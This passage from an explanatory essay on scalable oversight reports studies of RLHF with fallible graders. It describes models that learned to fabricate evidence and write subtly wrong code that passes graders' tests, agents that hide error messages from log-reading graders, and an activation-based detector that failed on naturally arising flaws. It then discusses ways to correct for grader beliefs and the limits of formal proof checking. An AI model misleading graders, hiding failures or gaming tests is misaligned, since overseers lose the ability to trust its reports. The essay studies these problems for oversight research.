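The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general comparisons of chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest available tests. This imitated the graders, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests per program.

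| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

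The models' accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. In the first row, people's verdicts ended up less accurate than chance, and people also became more confident in their mistakes.

After training, the question-answering model chose evidence selectively or made it up, and built consistent arguments on false premises. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for. Its incorrect programs often passed every test the graders wrote.

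Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the programs in their own study. A developer who had tested the detector only on the deliberately trained model would have trusted it too much.

The time limits explain part of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so the questions weren't beyond human judgment. But the first reward model was also trained on judgments from people without a time limit, and the model trained with it still learned to mislead people in a hurry. A company can give its graders more time, but longer and harder work takes more time to judge, and these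 were small models doing familiar tasks.

Experts can misjudge proposals even without time pressure. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had researchers carry out research ideas, some from people and some from a language model, and compared reviewers' ratings before and after. Ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, so how promising an idea looked at first was a poorer guide to the model's ideas than to people's. If developers had rewarded the model for the first set of ratings, they would have trained it to write ideas that look promising on paper.

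### When judges see only part of the behavior

A judge with unlimited time and expertise can still be wrong about something that happened out of sight. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping on video, and people rewarded it as if it had grasped the ball.

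*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF when the grader sees only some observations, such as a log file. In the paper's model, the grader forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the behavior by its expected value under that belief. Training therefore favors the policy that looks best to the grader.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time, and that the outcomes have these values:

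| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to a grader who suspects hiding 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success message | 10 | 10 |
| Failure, reported | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Failure, hidden | Nothing | −8 | −2 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −2 |

When the log is empty, the grader thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent didn't try, so it values the outcome at 0.25 × (−8) = −2 on average. An agent that reports its errors has an average value of 2.5. An agent that hides them has a true average value of 1, but the grader estimates it at 4, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, training would stop favoring hiding if the grader put the chance of a hidden failure behind an empty log above 62.5%.

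A grader who is too suspicious causes a different problem. For example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious grader assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce a long, detailed log that the grader would rather not read, because it would be rated lower if it stayed silent. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification." They call the hiding of errors "deceptive inflation," though the term doesn't require any intention to deceive.

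They prove that if graders' observations lead RLHF to a policy that is not truly optimal, at least one of these problems must occur. The main step is a simple identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that RLHF favors looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. The graders must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that the same behavior always produces the same observations, that comparisons are unlimited, and that graders choose consistently according to their beliefs. Real graders are less consistent, so Lang and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in practice.

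### Learning from judges who are mistaken

A developer who knows what the graders believed can correct for their mistakes. If a grader praises the robot hand because they think it grasped the ball, the developer can record this as praise for grasping, and reward the hand only when it actually grasps the ball.

This works only if the graders' beliefs distinguish between the cases that matter. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Suppose graders think both cases are equally likely and rate a success at 10. That rating fits a value of 10 for each case, but it also fits 20 for success with hiding switched on and 0 for success with it off. Even unlimited feedback can't rule out the second pair, which rewards the agent for preparing to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call what the feedback leaves undetermined the "ambiguity." They show that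 without ambiguity, a small mistake about the graders' beliefs leads to only a small mistake about the graders' values.

In four tests on the researchers' toy examples, accounting for the graders' beliefs led to the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback still left some ambiguity.

People don't form beliefs about every detail of what a computer did, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program runs or has a security hole. Lang and Forré assume that people value a behavior by adding up the values of its features. Under this assumption, the feedback is sufficient if the combinations of features that graders believe they see, taken together, cover every feature that real behavior can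 have.

Suppose a grader gives a working program 5 points without noticing its security hole. If the grader never notices a hole in any program, the developer can't learn from the ratings how much the grader dislikes holes, and a reward model that favors holes would fit the data. But if the grader notices a hole in another working program and gives it −3, the hole must have lowered the rating by 8 points. The developer can then correct the first program's rating from 5 to −3, even though the grader still hasn't noticed its hole.

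This result is hopeful for unfamiliar behavior because people don't have to judge a strange plan correctly, provided its effects are of kinds they have recognized and rated elsewhere. But the developer needs some other way to know that the hole is there, and an accurate account of what the grader believed. Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model's internal concepts might be used in place of the graders' own, but they haven't tested this. The method also can't help with an effect that nobody has a concept for. For example, a survey of refrigerator owners in the 1950s would not have revealed how much they cared about the ozone layer.

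### Checking a proof without understanding it

People can sometimes rely on a mathematical result that none of them has followed from beginning to end. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in Understanding AI (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

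The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, as it reports in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, later ran his own computer checks and confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version.

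The proof checker Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how strange the step is or whether anyone can see its purpose, and neither fatigue nor a persuasive argument can affect it. A system could in principle exploit a bug in the checker, which is one reason to run several independent checkers.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean would also accept a flawless proof of a slightly different statement. But the statement is far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians have known what the hypothesis means for more than 160 years. They can check the statement themselves and leave the millions of lines of proof to the computer.

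So Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to every product of a more capable system, but it still applies to most plans, because nobody can write down exactly what would make them good. A company can require that a program return a sorted list and check a proof that it does, but it can't list everything that a reorganization of its network should leave undamaged. If the Sympy developers had asked only for a proof that the library accepts ordinary points when "evaluate" is off, CodeStory's patch would have met the requirement, and the library would still have accepted imaginary coordinates.

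A proof about the real world also depends on premises that no proof checker can test. Developers might prove that an agent can't affect outside systems as long as its machine has no internet connection. In Anthropic's 2026 security exercises, the machines were connected by mistake, so the agents would have reached those systems even though the proof was valid.
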